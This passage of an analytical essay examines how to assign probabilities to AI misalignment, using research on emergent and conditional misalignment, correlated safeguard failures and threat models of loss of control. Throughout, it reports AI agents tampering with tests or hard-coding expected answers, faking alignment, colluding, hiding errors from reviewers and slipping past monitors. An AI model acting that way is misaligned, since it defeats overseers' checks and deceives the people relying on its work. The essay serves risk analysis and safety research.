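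Even the yes-or-no label on a single answer is based on a scale. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work in having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so two coherent answers with alignment scores of 29 and 31 would get different labels.

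A cutoff like this can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, every answer is coherent, and training lowers the average score steadily from 60 to 20. As the average falls from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. A researcher who saw only the shares might report that misalignment appeared in the middle of training.

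### Training it in and out

A real jump would help the defenders by giving them a natural boundary between aligned and misaligned systems. Earlier research had reported a sharp transition during fine-tuning, and Rao and colleagues looked for it in a model with 14 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and ran the same cycle in the opposite order. During training they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each.

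Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment. They also saw the model's parameters abruptly change direction about 200 steps into the first phase, but this did not recur in later phases, and such internal signs did not consistently match the model's behavior. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist further corruption, but this depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

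This result comes from one model, mostly with one dataset, so a sharp transition may still exist elsewhere. But it gives little support for a natural boundary between aligned and misaligned models. It also means that a probability of misalignment needs a date. An estimate made before the latest round of training describes a different system, much as a valve's failure rate does not apply to its replacement.

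A good score after retraining also does not prove that the misalignment has gone. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then appear aligned on the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the coding data. Rao and colleagues used the standard questions, so some of the recoveries they measured could have been partial in the same way.

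### The right prompt

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and produced it in several ways. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, then asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. When 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the instruction and 25.0% of the time with it. For GPT-4.1, the figures were under 2.1% and 43.3%.

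In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was ordinary recipes. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Ordinary instructions can have a similar effect in AI agents. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports how often agents behaved in a misaligned way under different framings:

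| Framing | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Explicit goal (baseline) | 70.3% |
| Goal left implicit | 44.2% |
| Ethics based on rules | 65.6% |
| Ethics based on the greatest overall benefit | 98.7% |
| Agent told that it is responsible for the outcome | 57.6% |

With a threshold of 60%, these agents are misaligned when their goal is explicit and aligned when it is implicit.

Defenders of PRA have a good reply, because reliability engineers solved the same problem in software with the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Weighting failure rates by those frequencies also works for GPT-4o. Its overall rate of misaligned answers is at most 0.65% if one prompt in 100 contains the coding instruction, and at most 12.7% if half do. Context dependence therefore doesn't rule out assigning a probability, but the probability must account for where the system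 will be used.

The reply depends on knowing which inputs matter. Engineers at a nuclear plant know roughly which sensor readings indicate an emergency. Nobody would guess from a safety test that a fishing trip is a hazard unless they knew about the recipes. Some triggers are stranger. Developers sometimes add a statement to bad training examples to make the behavior acceptable in that setting, so that the model does not learn to misbehave in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that statements of a similar form could later trigger misaligned behavior, even if they had the opposite meaning.

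The overall rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code in the training data, but on some individual questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. An analyst who interpolated between two measured mixtures could therefore be wrong about a particular question even if both measurements were accurate.

### Consistent aims and incoherent errors

A rate of 30% can come from a settled aim that shows itself in some situations or from something closer to noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

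error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

Take two software agents that each tamper with their tests in 30% of attempts. One always tampers in the same 30% of tasks and never in the others. The other has a 30% chance of tampering in any attempt at any task. Count an attempt as 1 if the agent tampers and 0 if it does not:

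| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampers in the same tasks every time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampers at random | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |

The random agent resembles the sticking valve. If the developers run each task eleven times and use the majority result, the random agent tampers in about 8% of tasks. The consistent agent still tampers in 30%, because its disposition is a fixed feature of the design, like the controller's flaw. A leaf for a misaligned goal fits the consistent agent much better. Random tampering belongs on a separate leaf with an ordinary failure rate.

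Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial models and a family of open ones on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models in the open family were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

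If they are right, an analyst should move some probability from the goal leaf to a leaf for erratic failure. A cautious defender could say that this evidence alone doesn't justify moving much of it, because most of the tasks had a correct answer that the models were trying to reach, and getting a chemistry question wrong is not misalignment. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives behind their tasks were sound, and they worry that bias would dominate where an objective is badly specified, as it was for the software agent that earned its reward by passing tests.

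A stable aim can also look like noise on this measure if the agent pursues it in different ways. An agent aiming to get its code to pass might delete a check on one attempt, edit the expected answer on the next and solve the problem honestly on the third.

### A question for a clairvoyant

Defenders can respond to all of this by defining the event more carefully. Decision analysts check a definition with the clairvoyant test, in which they imagine someone who knows every fact about the past and the future. If that person could say whether the event happened without asking what the analyst meant, the event is defined well enough to have a probability.

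"The system is misaligned" fails the test. "The agent alters its tests in at least one in ten of the coding tasks it cannot solve" comes much closer to passing, if the analyst lists the tasks. The workshop participants wondered whether Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage, which also looks definite, should include money spent on defense. They also thought the figure didn't fit well with some of the takeovers they discussed, which included covert ones that worked through manipulation and economic pressure.

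Carlsmith concedes that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. He encourages others to make them more precise, but warns that too much precision can leave out relevant scenarios. The tampering definition, for example, is clear only because it covers a single kind of misalignment.

Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behavior has a deeper problem with the test. A clairvoyant who knew every input the system will receive and every computation inside it would still need a rule for deciding whether an action came from the system's objectives or from a mistake. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous account of this distinction and doubts that it is always a deep one.

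Researchers also define the same word differently. Bowkis and colleagues describe a research program in which each safety assessment ends with a probability that the next AI agent is not "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They point out that other common definitions cover only systems that behave well in training to gain power later. An agent that schemes in their sense without seeking power would not count as scheming under the narrower definitions, so two assessors could agree on every fact and still report different probabilities.

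### Where to put the threshold

Once the behavior is clear, the analyst has to choose a cutoff for how often it must occur to count as misalignment. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. This model would count as misaligned under a cutoff of 10% but not under one of 50%.

For a new agent, the analyst doesn't know the rate and can only spread credence over the possible values. The figures here are invented:

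| Share of impossible tasks in which the agent tampers | Credence | Average rate within the range | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0.60 | 0.2% | 0.0012 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.20 | 4% | 0.0080 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.15 | 25% | 0.0375 |
| Over 50% | 0.05 | 75% | 0.0375 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0842 |

The probability that the agent is misaligned is 0.40 if the threshold is 1%, 0.20 if it is 10% and 0.05 if it is 50%. Critics are right that the leaf's value depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold, which changes it by up to a factor of eight in this case.

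The overall chance of tampering in one task does not have to depend on the threshold. With the threshold at 10%, the agents above it tamper at an average rate of 37.5% and those below it at 1.15%, so the total is 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.0115, or 0.0842 again. Any other threshold gives the same total as long as the analyst recalculates the averages and keeps a branch for agents below the threshold. It is a mistake to treat those agents as harmless, which would leave out more than half of the total if the threshold were 50%.

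A threshold is acceptable as a convention for treating misalignment as a yes-or-no event, but an estimate such as "a 5% chance of misalignment" should come with its cutoff, and it should not be compared with someone else's 40%, which may use a different cutoff.

### More than two states

The analyst could also drop the threshold and keep all four rows. Misalignment would then be a variable with four states, like a valve that can open to different degrees. The states exclude one another, so they cannot go into the tree as four independent leaves. The analyst would instead calculate the tree once for each state and weight the results by the credences, as the Lewis reviewers did with rival models of a reactor.

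Using four states instead of two may improve accuracy only slightly. If the agent tampers at its average rate and independently each time, the four states give a 27% chance that it tampers at least once over ten impossible tasks, while two states, divided at 10%, give 29%. Two states are enough for an analyst who needs only the right order of magnitude.

Adding states also means estimating more probabilities. Every safeguard needs a failure probability for each state, so three safeguards require twelve numbers with four states, instead of six with two. If the agent's rate can fall into any of the four ranges in each of five settings, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. A model with a state for each combination would need far more data than anyone has, although a model with a single state for "aligned" would have missed GPT-4o's behavior on fishing trips.

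A single scale of misalignment may not exist. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* covers models trained to have different faults. Models that tended to flatter users misbehaved 77.6% of the time, and those with emergent misalignment 18.0%. The flattering models misbehaved more often, but few people would call them more dangerous than a model that might recommend poison. Ordering the states by severity therefore requires judging harm as well as measuring frequency.

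### Counting behavior instead

Carlsmith mentions that one could avoid these difficulties by setting alignment aside and looking only at unintended or catastrophic behavior, whatever its source. The basic event would then be something like "the agent alters a test file during its next thousand tasks". A clairvoyant could easily tell whether this happened, and so could the developers, by checking the files afterwards. They could count past cases and estimate a rate without deciding what the agent was trying to do.

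Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm just to count how often it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. This judgment brings back much of the uncertainty that the behavioral definition was meant to avoid.

Even when counts are available, the share of agents that misbehave is not the probability that an agent is misaligned. Suppose that 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) in a security evaluation join an attack on an outside company. If the agents can exchange messages, one agent's decision to join may influence the next, and the 1,200 cases are then closer to a single trial than to 1,200 independent ones. The 58% also comes from one evaluation that went wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often such agents would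 attack anything in other work. And joining is a behavior that can have different causes, since some agents might join because of an aim they already had, and others because the messages they read made the attack look like part of the task.

The main drawback of a behavioral definition is that it no longer identifies the cause. In a fault tree, "the agent alters a test file" is more like an intermediate event than a leaf, with a misaligned goal, a misread instruction and a random slip as possible causes below it. An analyst can treat it as an undeveloped event, but the developers need to know the cause to choose a remedy. Clearer instructions would help if the agent misunderstood, and repeated attempts would help if it made a random slip, while a misaligned goal might call for new training.

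Analysts also need a credence in the goal to predict what happens after a change. Suppose a software agent has altered test files in 3% of its tasks, and the developers respond by making those files read-only. If the agent altered them out of a habit of tidying up, this solves the problem. If it is disposed to get the tests to pass by any means, it may write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, say in 2% of tasks. Given the same record of altered files, an analyst whose credence in that disposition is 0.1 should expect cheating in 0.2% of tasks, and one whose credence is 0.9 should expect it in 1.8%.

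## Whether safeguards fail independently of a misaligned goal, 2008 to 2026

An agent disposed to pass its tests by any means may look for another way to pass once developers make the test files read-only. Terrorists also adapt to safeguards, unlike pumps and valves, because they can study the defenses before choosing a target. Risk analysts were arguing about how to model terrorists several years before anyone drew a fault tree for advanced AI.

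### An attacker who can study the defenses

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced an assessment of bioterrorism risk. It used an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches into what could happen next. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including those where the terrorists make a decision. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and recommended that nobody use it to make decisions until the department had corrected the assessment's faults.

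Some of the faults were mathematical errors. The committee's more basic objection was that random variables, though appropriate for natural disasters, could not be the only way to represent an intelligent adversary's decisions. For decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The experts based their probabilities on past events, but terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to any weakness they see. The committee also believed that a first attack would change every assumption and number in the model, so the department could not reuse the same tree to estimate the risk of a second.

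The committee's report explains in detail why no alternative to probability is necessary. The committee wanted the department to supplement event trees with models in which the attacker pursues objectives. In one of these models, the defender invests in protection, the attacker responds to what they can see, and the defender then reacts with whatever those investments provided.

Ezell and four colleagues defended PRA in 2010, arguing that all probabilities are conditional on our current knowledge and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural or engineered systems. They multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and by its consequences.

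Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with several small examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. The attacker chooses the middle one, which makes any ranking wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one.

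Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. In another example, attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and the attacker can afford only one of them. A conventional PRA predicts B, so the defender protects B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work, and will switch to A on learning that B would fail. A successful attack kills a million people at an unprotected target, 100,000 at a heavily protected one, and 200,000 at either target if the defender splits the budget. The expected number of deaths depends on what the attacker can find out:

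| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths if the defender protects B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies has no single correct probability for attack A. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that defense is splitting the budget, which has a worst case of 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000.

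Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot condition on knowledge they don't have.

Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can have a credence about an attacker's choice. Someone who gives each row of the table a probability of one third should put the chance of attack A at 0.23. With the same weights, the average number of deaths is 194,000 for protecting B and 136,000 for splitting the budget, so even an ordinary expected-value calculation now gives good advice. But the analyst can only get these figures by first modeling what the attacker might know, which is what the committee meant by an output. Brown and Cox accept that such modeling is possible. They object to analysts who skip the model and ask experts for the number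 directly, not to expert judgment as such.

Later work compared the two approaches or tried to combine them. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied both to screening shipping containers for radiological material. They modeled the terrorist's decisions either as uncertainties for the defender or as choices by the attacker. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis, a hybrid of risk analysis and game theory. Unlike standard game theory, it does not assume that the two sides have common knowledge.

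### From terrorists to AI systems

In a fault tree for AI, this objection applies to the safeguards more than to the goal. Terrorists look at the defenses before deciding whether to attack, so the probability of an attack depends on them. An AI system either has a misaligned goal at deployment or lacks one, and it does not acquire the goal by looking at its safeguards. An analyst's credence of 0.1 that the system has the goal can therefore stay the same whether the developers employ one reviewer or five.

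If the system can learn about a safeguard and adjust to it, the probability that the safeguard fails depends on the system as well as on the safeguard. In that case, an analyst who takes this probability from a table of failure rates makes the same mistake as the experts who assigned a probability to a terrorist's decision.

The comparison with terrorism is limited because Homeland Security knew that terrorists existed and had some idea of what they wanted, whereas the AI analyst doesn't know whether there is an opponent. It is hard to model a trained network as an adversary who maximizes its objectives when those objectives, if it has any, are unknown. Some misaligned systems also would not change their behavior in response to safeguards. An agent that tampers with its tests out of habit may do so at the same rate whatever safeguards developers add, in which case an ordinary failure rate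 measured on that agent would be adequate.

Developers also have an advantage over counterterrorism analysts because they can copy an AI system, restart it and give it the same task thousands of times. How far the results apply to real use is a separate question.

### Ten techniques with a shared cause of failure

Safeguards can also fail together when nothing is trying to defeat them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components at once, as the uncured coating did to the relays at the German reactor. Common causes matter for AI because developers rely on defense in depth, which means several layers of protection that may each stop a failure that gets past the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual calculation multiplies the layers' failure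 probabilities, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk of disaster depends on whether safety techniques fail independently. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. If there are instead ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, and a disaster requires all ten to fail, the risk is one in ten billion when they fail independently. When their failures are perfectly correlated, the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique.

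The first result no longer holds if failures are even modestly correlated. Suppose a condition with a probability of 0.01 defeats all ten techniques, and their other failures are independent. Each technique still fails with probability 0.1, but the chance that all ten fail is now about 0.01, a hundred million times the figure for independent techniques. Two such techniques would leave a risk of 0.018, and adding the other eight would only lower it to about 0.01.

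To find out which techniques might have a common cause of failure, Dung and Mai examined seven ways of making an AI system safe:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another AI, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
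- In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering locates patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and modifies them.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and developers then train stronger AIs on the results.

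They compared these techniques against seven conditions, which they call failure modes. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. "Yes" means that the technique is vulnerable to the condition:

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
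| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Conflicting |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Conflicting |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
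| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alignment training generalizes in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries marked "conflicting" are those where Dung and Mai's summary clears iterated amplification but their discussion treats the condition as a risk.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, the techniques that need few extra resources, share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this to a common training method. Developers first train a network on a huge amount of data, which gives it most of its abilities, and then adjust its behavior with examples and feedback. All three techniques are part of the second stage, so a problem that arises in the first can affect all of them. They also depend on feedback, which is of little use if the rater cannot tell good work from bad.

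A developer who already uses RLHF therefore gains little variety by adding RLAIF, which is vulnerable to the same five conditions and also to collusion. Representation engineering is vulnerable to only two of the five. It shares only one clear weakness with debate, dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai recommend research on whether developers can combine these two techniques. They also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the other techniques.

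They describe the analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain, and give no probabilities outside the ten-technique example. Knowing that two techniques share a failure condition isn't enough to tell how strongly their failures are correlated. Suppose the condition has a probability of 0.2, and each technique fails half the time when it holds and never otherwise, so each fails with probability 0.1. The probability that both fail is 0.1 if they always fail together, but only 0.05 if their failures are independent once the condition holds. If they shared no condition and failed independently, it would be 0.01.

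These techniques also have a different place in the tree from a human reviewer, because they are meant to prevent a misaligned goal. Their failures are therefore among its causes, as in Barrett and Baum's model, and correlation among those failures raises the credence that the system has the goal. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a system that is already misaligned. The misaligned goal can itself cause those measures to fail together.

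The two groups partly overlap. Dung and Mai worry that combining representation engineering with training may produce a better deceiver instead of an honest system. The same technique could then affect both the probability of a misaligned goal and the chance of noticing it.

### One average for two kinds of system

Suppose that the analyst's credence in a misaligned goal is 0.1, and that three safeguards stand between a forbidden edit and the finished program: a human reviewer, an automated monitor and a final check before release. Each fails with probability 0.7 if the system is misaligned and 0.1 if it is not. The average failure rate of a safeguard is

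0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16.

An analyst who treats the goal and the safeguards as four independent leaves under an AND gate gets

0.1 × 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.0004.

But the safeguards have to stop a misaligned system, and against such a system each of them fails with probability 0.7. The correct figure is

0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.034,

which is about 84 times as high. The analyst in the first calculation has the right credence and the right average for every safeguard. The mistake is to use an average that comes mostly from aligned systems in a branch that contains only misaligned ones.

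The error grows with the number of safeguards, because each one multiplies it by 0.7/0.16, or about 4.4:

| Number of safeguards | Using the average rate | Using the rate for misaligned systems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.049 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.034 | 84 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.017 | 1,603 |

Going from one safeguard to five reduces the risk about fourfold, although it seems to reduce it about 1,500-fold. A developer who believed the larger figure might stop looking for a better kind of safeguard.

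The same multiplication was valid for Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect channel because the other channel's failure rate did not depend on whether the first was perfect. But here each safeguard's failure rate is seven times as high if the misaligned goal is present.

Brown and Cox give a terrorism example in which an average over two hidden types is misleading in another way. Invented records of past attacks suggest that the defender is far more vulnerable to attack A than to attack B. The attackers, however, know that some of them are well trained and others are not:

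| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less well trained | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

For both types of attacker, B is about twice as likely to succeed as A. A looks more successful in the totals because the well-trained attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who relies on the totals will strengthen the defenses against A and push attackers towards B, which works better.

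Safeguards against AI could produce the same pattern. If developers send their most suspicious systems to a human reviewer and the rest to an automated monitor, the reviewer may fail more often overall but less often on each kind of system. Average failure rates would then rank the two safeguards in the wrong order, although defenders of PRA often regard the ranking as more reliable than the total.

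### Giving the tree a condition

Defenders of PRA can repair the calculation and keep the credence of 0.1 in a misaligned goal. One way is to treat the goal as a house event, which the analyst switches on or off. With the event on, each of the three safeguards has a 0.7 probability of failing, so the probability that all three fail is 0.7³, or 0.343. Multiplying by the credence gives 0.034. A separate branch covers accidents with aligned systems.

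Every leaf that depends on the goal needs a second probability for the case in which the system is misaligned. If the analyst switches on the misaligned-goal event but leaves the safeguards' failure probabilities at 0.16, the tree gives 0.004 instead of 0.343.

This repair separates the disputed credence that a system is misaligned from the strength of the safeguards. A reader whose credence is 0.01 can multiply it by 0.343 to get about 0.003, while a reader whose credence is 0.5 gets about 0.17. A regulator who trusts neither credence can still ask whether a 34% chance of harm from a misaligned system is acceptable.

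Another way is to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table that lists its probability for every combination of states of its direct causes. Here the misaligned goal is a direct cause of all three safeguard failures. Its table contains the credence of 0.1, and each safeguard's table gives a failure probability of 0.7 if the system is misaligned and 0.1 if it is not. The probability that the system is misaligned and all three safeguards fail is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, which is again 0.034.

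A failure also changes the probabilities in the network. If the reviewer misses a forbidden edit, Bayes' rule raises the credence in a misaligned goal from 0.1 to 0.07/0.16, or 0.44, ignoring what the attempt itself reveals about the system. The chance that the monitor also fails then rises from 0.16 to 0.36. If the monitor does fail, the credence rises to 0.84 and the chance that the final check fails rises to 0.61. A fault tree with fixed, independent leaves would keep each safeguard's chance of failure at 0.16.

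Both repairs rely on conditional independence, which means that events are independent once a third fact is known, even if they are dependent while it is unknown. The figure of 0.034 is correct only if the three safeguards fail independently given that the system is misaligned, which may be false. If the monitor and the final check use the same AI model and always fail together, the misaligned system gets past all three safeguards with probability 0.7 × 0.7, and the total is 0.049. The analyst can represent this shared failure in the network by giving those two safeguards another common parent.

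If the analyst does not know how the three failures are related, the total could be as high as 0.07, which it would reach if the safeguards always failed together. It could not be lower than 0.01, because three events with a probability of 0.7 each must all occur together at least 10% of the time. Even this minimum is 24 times the 0.0004 from the first calculation, so using the average rate underestimates the total however the failures depend on each other.

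### Numbers that nobody has measured

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still ask where the 0.7 came from. A developer can get a good estimate of the 0.1 by testing the reviewer on a thousand mistakes by well-behaved systems, but that test provides no estimate of the 0.7 because it includes no misaligned systems. If the developer uses 0.1 instead of 0.7 in the tree, the total is 0.0001, 343 times too low in this example.

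The result is very sensitive to the missing number, the safeguards' failure rate against misaligned systems. With the credence fixed at 0.1 and the three safeguards conditionally independent, raising that rate from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the total 27-fold, from 0.0027 to 0.073. Doubling the credence only doubles the total. Analysts who spend most of their effort on the probability of the goal may therefore neglect the failure rates, which matter more.

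Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think these numbers will be hard to obtain. Researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. Misalignment in such models is often easy to catch because their intentions appear in their reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive. A safeguard that works well against them may work much worse against a more capable system.

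Researchers can also study model organisms, which are models they deliberately make misaligned. Testing a safeguard on one gives a failure rate for a system known to be misaligned, which is the kind of number the fault tree needs. But someone still has to judge how well the result applies to the system developers want to deploy, and Bowkis and colleagues consider human judgment systematically flawed on such tasks.

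One proposed experiment would estimate how often research review fails when an AI system is trying to deceive the reviewers. A red team would instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, with help from AI, would try to find them. The failure rate would be the share of errors that the second team missed. However, the agent would be following instructions, and a system with a misaligned goal of its own might behave differently.

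A defender can reply that engineers also borrow failure rates from similar equipment, and that even a poor estimate of the right quantity is better than a precise estimate of something else. This is reasonable if the analyst shows how uncertain the estimate is. However, reactor engineers could check their borrowed rates as plants accumulated years of operation, while developers cannot safely collect such a record for advanced misaligned systems.

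Even without a measurement, the tree gives an upper bound. If every safeguard failed against a misaligned system, the total would equal the credence, 0.1. The analyst can also calculate how good the safeguards must be to meet a target. To bring the total below 0.001 with a credence of 0.1, a misaligned system must get past all three safeguards less than 1% of the time. If the safeguards are equally good and conditionally independent, each may fail at most about 22% of the time. The developers then know what they would have to demonstrate, and a regulator can ask whether any of the tests they have run could demonstrate it.

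The lesson of the terrorism dispute applies here too. If a system adjusts to its safeguards, a 22% rate measured in a test may not last, and improving one safeguard may change how often another fails. Brown and Cox would advise choosing safeguards that give acceptable results over a range of conditional failure rates, instead of the set that looks best at one estimate.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

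The credence of 0.1 has to come from evidence, and pieces of evidence can fail together just as safeguards can. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that AI agents have written ten research papers, each providing evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they indicate that scheming is very unlikely. But they might all rely on one theory, the persona selection model, to understand how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, scheming is much more likely than the ten papers suggest.

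Suppose the credence that the agent is scheming starts at 10%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent results divide the odds of scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which reduces the credence to about 0.01%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong. If it is wrong, every paper is as likely to reach its reassuring result whether or not the agent is scheming. The ten papers then divide the odds of scheming by only about five, and the credence that the agent is scheming falls to 2.2%, about 200 times the figure for independent papers. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at 2.2%. A study that raised confidence in the theory from 80% to 99% would reduce it to 0.12%.

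AI agents' shared weights and training are only one source of such correlation. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers may share biases and that researchers may use the same methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internals. Others can't be found by comparing the papers in pairs. For example, three papers could each have an even chance of being right, with every pair independent, yet never all be right at once.

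The links can also change suddenly. If the next agent acquires an ability that many papers assumed it lacked, their conclusions may all fail together. The more papers an assessment uses, the harder the links are to find. An AI agent could select the few most important papers, but then the assessment depends on that agent's judgment.

Bowkis and colleagues mention that Bayesian networks could help, since analysts already use them to map dependencies between pieces of evidence in a safety case. In the example, the shared theory would be a parent of all ten results. The analyst would still have to know that the papers share the theory and decide how likely it is to be wrong. The network does the arithmetic correctly, but only for dependencies that somebody has identified.

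The estimated probability of a misaligned goal and the safeguards' estimated failure rates can also be linked because they depend on the same theory, much as doubts about a shared hazard analysis linked the two channels of a reactor protection system. Suppose the analyst is 80% confident in a theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is right, the chance of a misaligned goal is 0.0001, and each of the three safeguards has a 30% chance of failing against a misaligned system. If it is wrong, the chance of the goal is 0.1 and each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. The averages are 0.02 for the goal and 0.42 for each safeguard. Multiplying them gives a 0.0015 probability that the goal is present and all three safeguards fail.

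The correct total is 0.015, about ten times as high, because if the system is misaligned, the theory is almost certainly wrong. An analyst who switches on the house event for misalignment therefore has to ask which other numbers in the tree would still be believable.

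## Two attempts of 2026 to put numbers on deception and scheming

Analysts rarely assign a probability to a misaligned goal as a basic event, but two groups came close in 2026. One built a model and estimated a probability of 0.20 that AI deceives its developers and about one in eight that humans lose control of AI. The other wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To satisfy it, engineers would have to keep the probability of harm from a scheming AI agent below 1 in 40,000.

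### A bow-tie with six threats

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event at the knot, with its possible causes on the left and consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to keep a cause from leading to the event, and barriers on the right are meant to limit the damage. The left half works like a fault tree and the right half like an event tree.

The bow-tie model appeared on Preprints.org in June 2026, without peer review. Its central event is humans losing control, by 2070, of an advanced AI that can act strategically on its own. The model includes six threats that could lead to this. It multiplies the probability of each threat by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds the six results.

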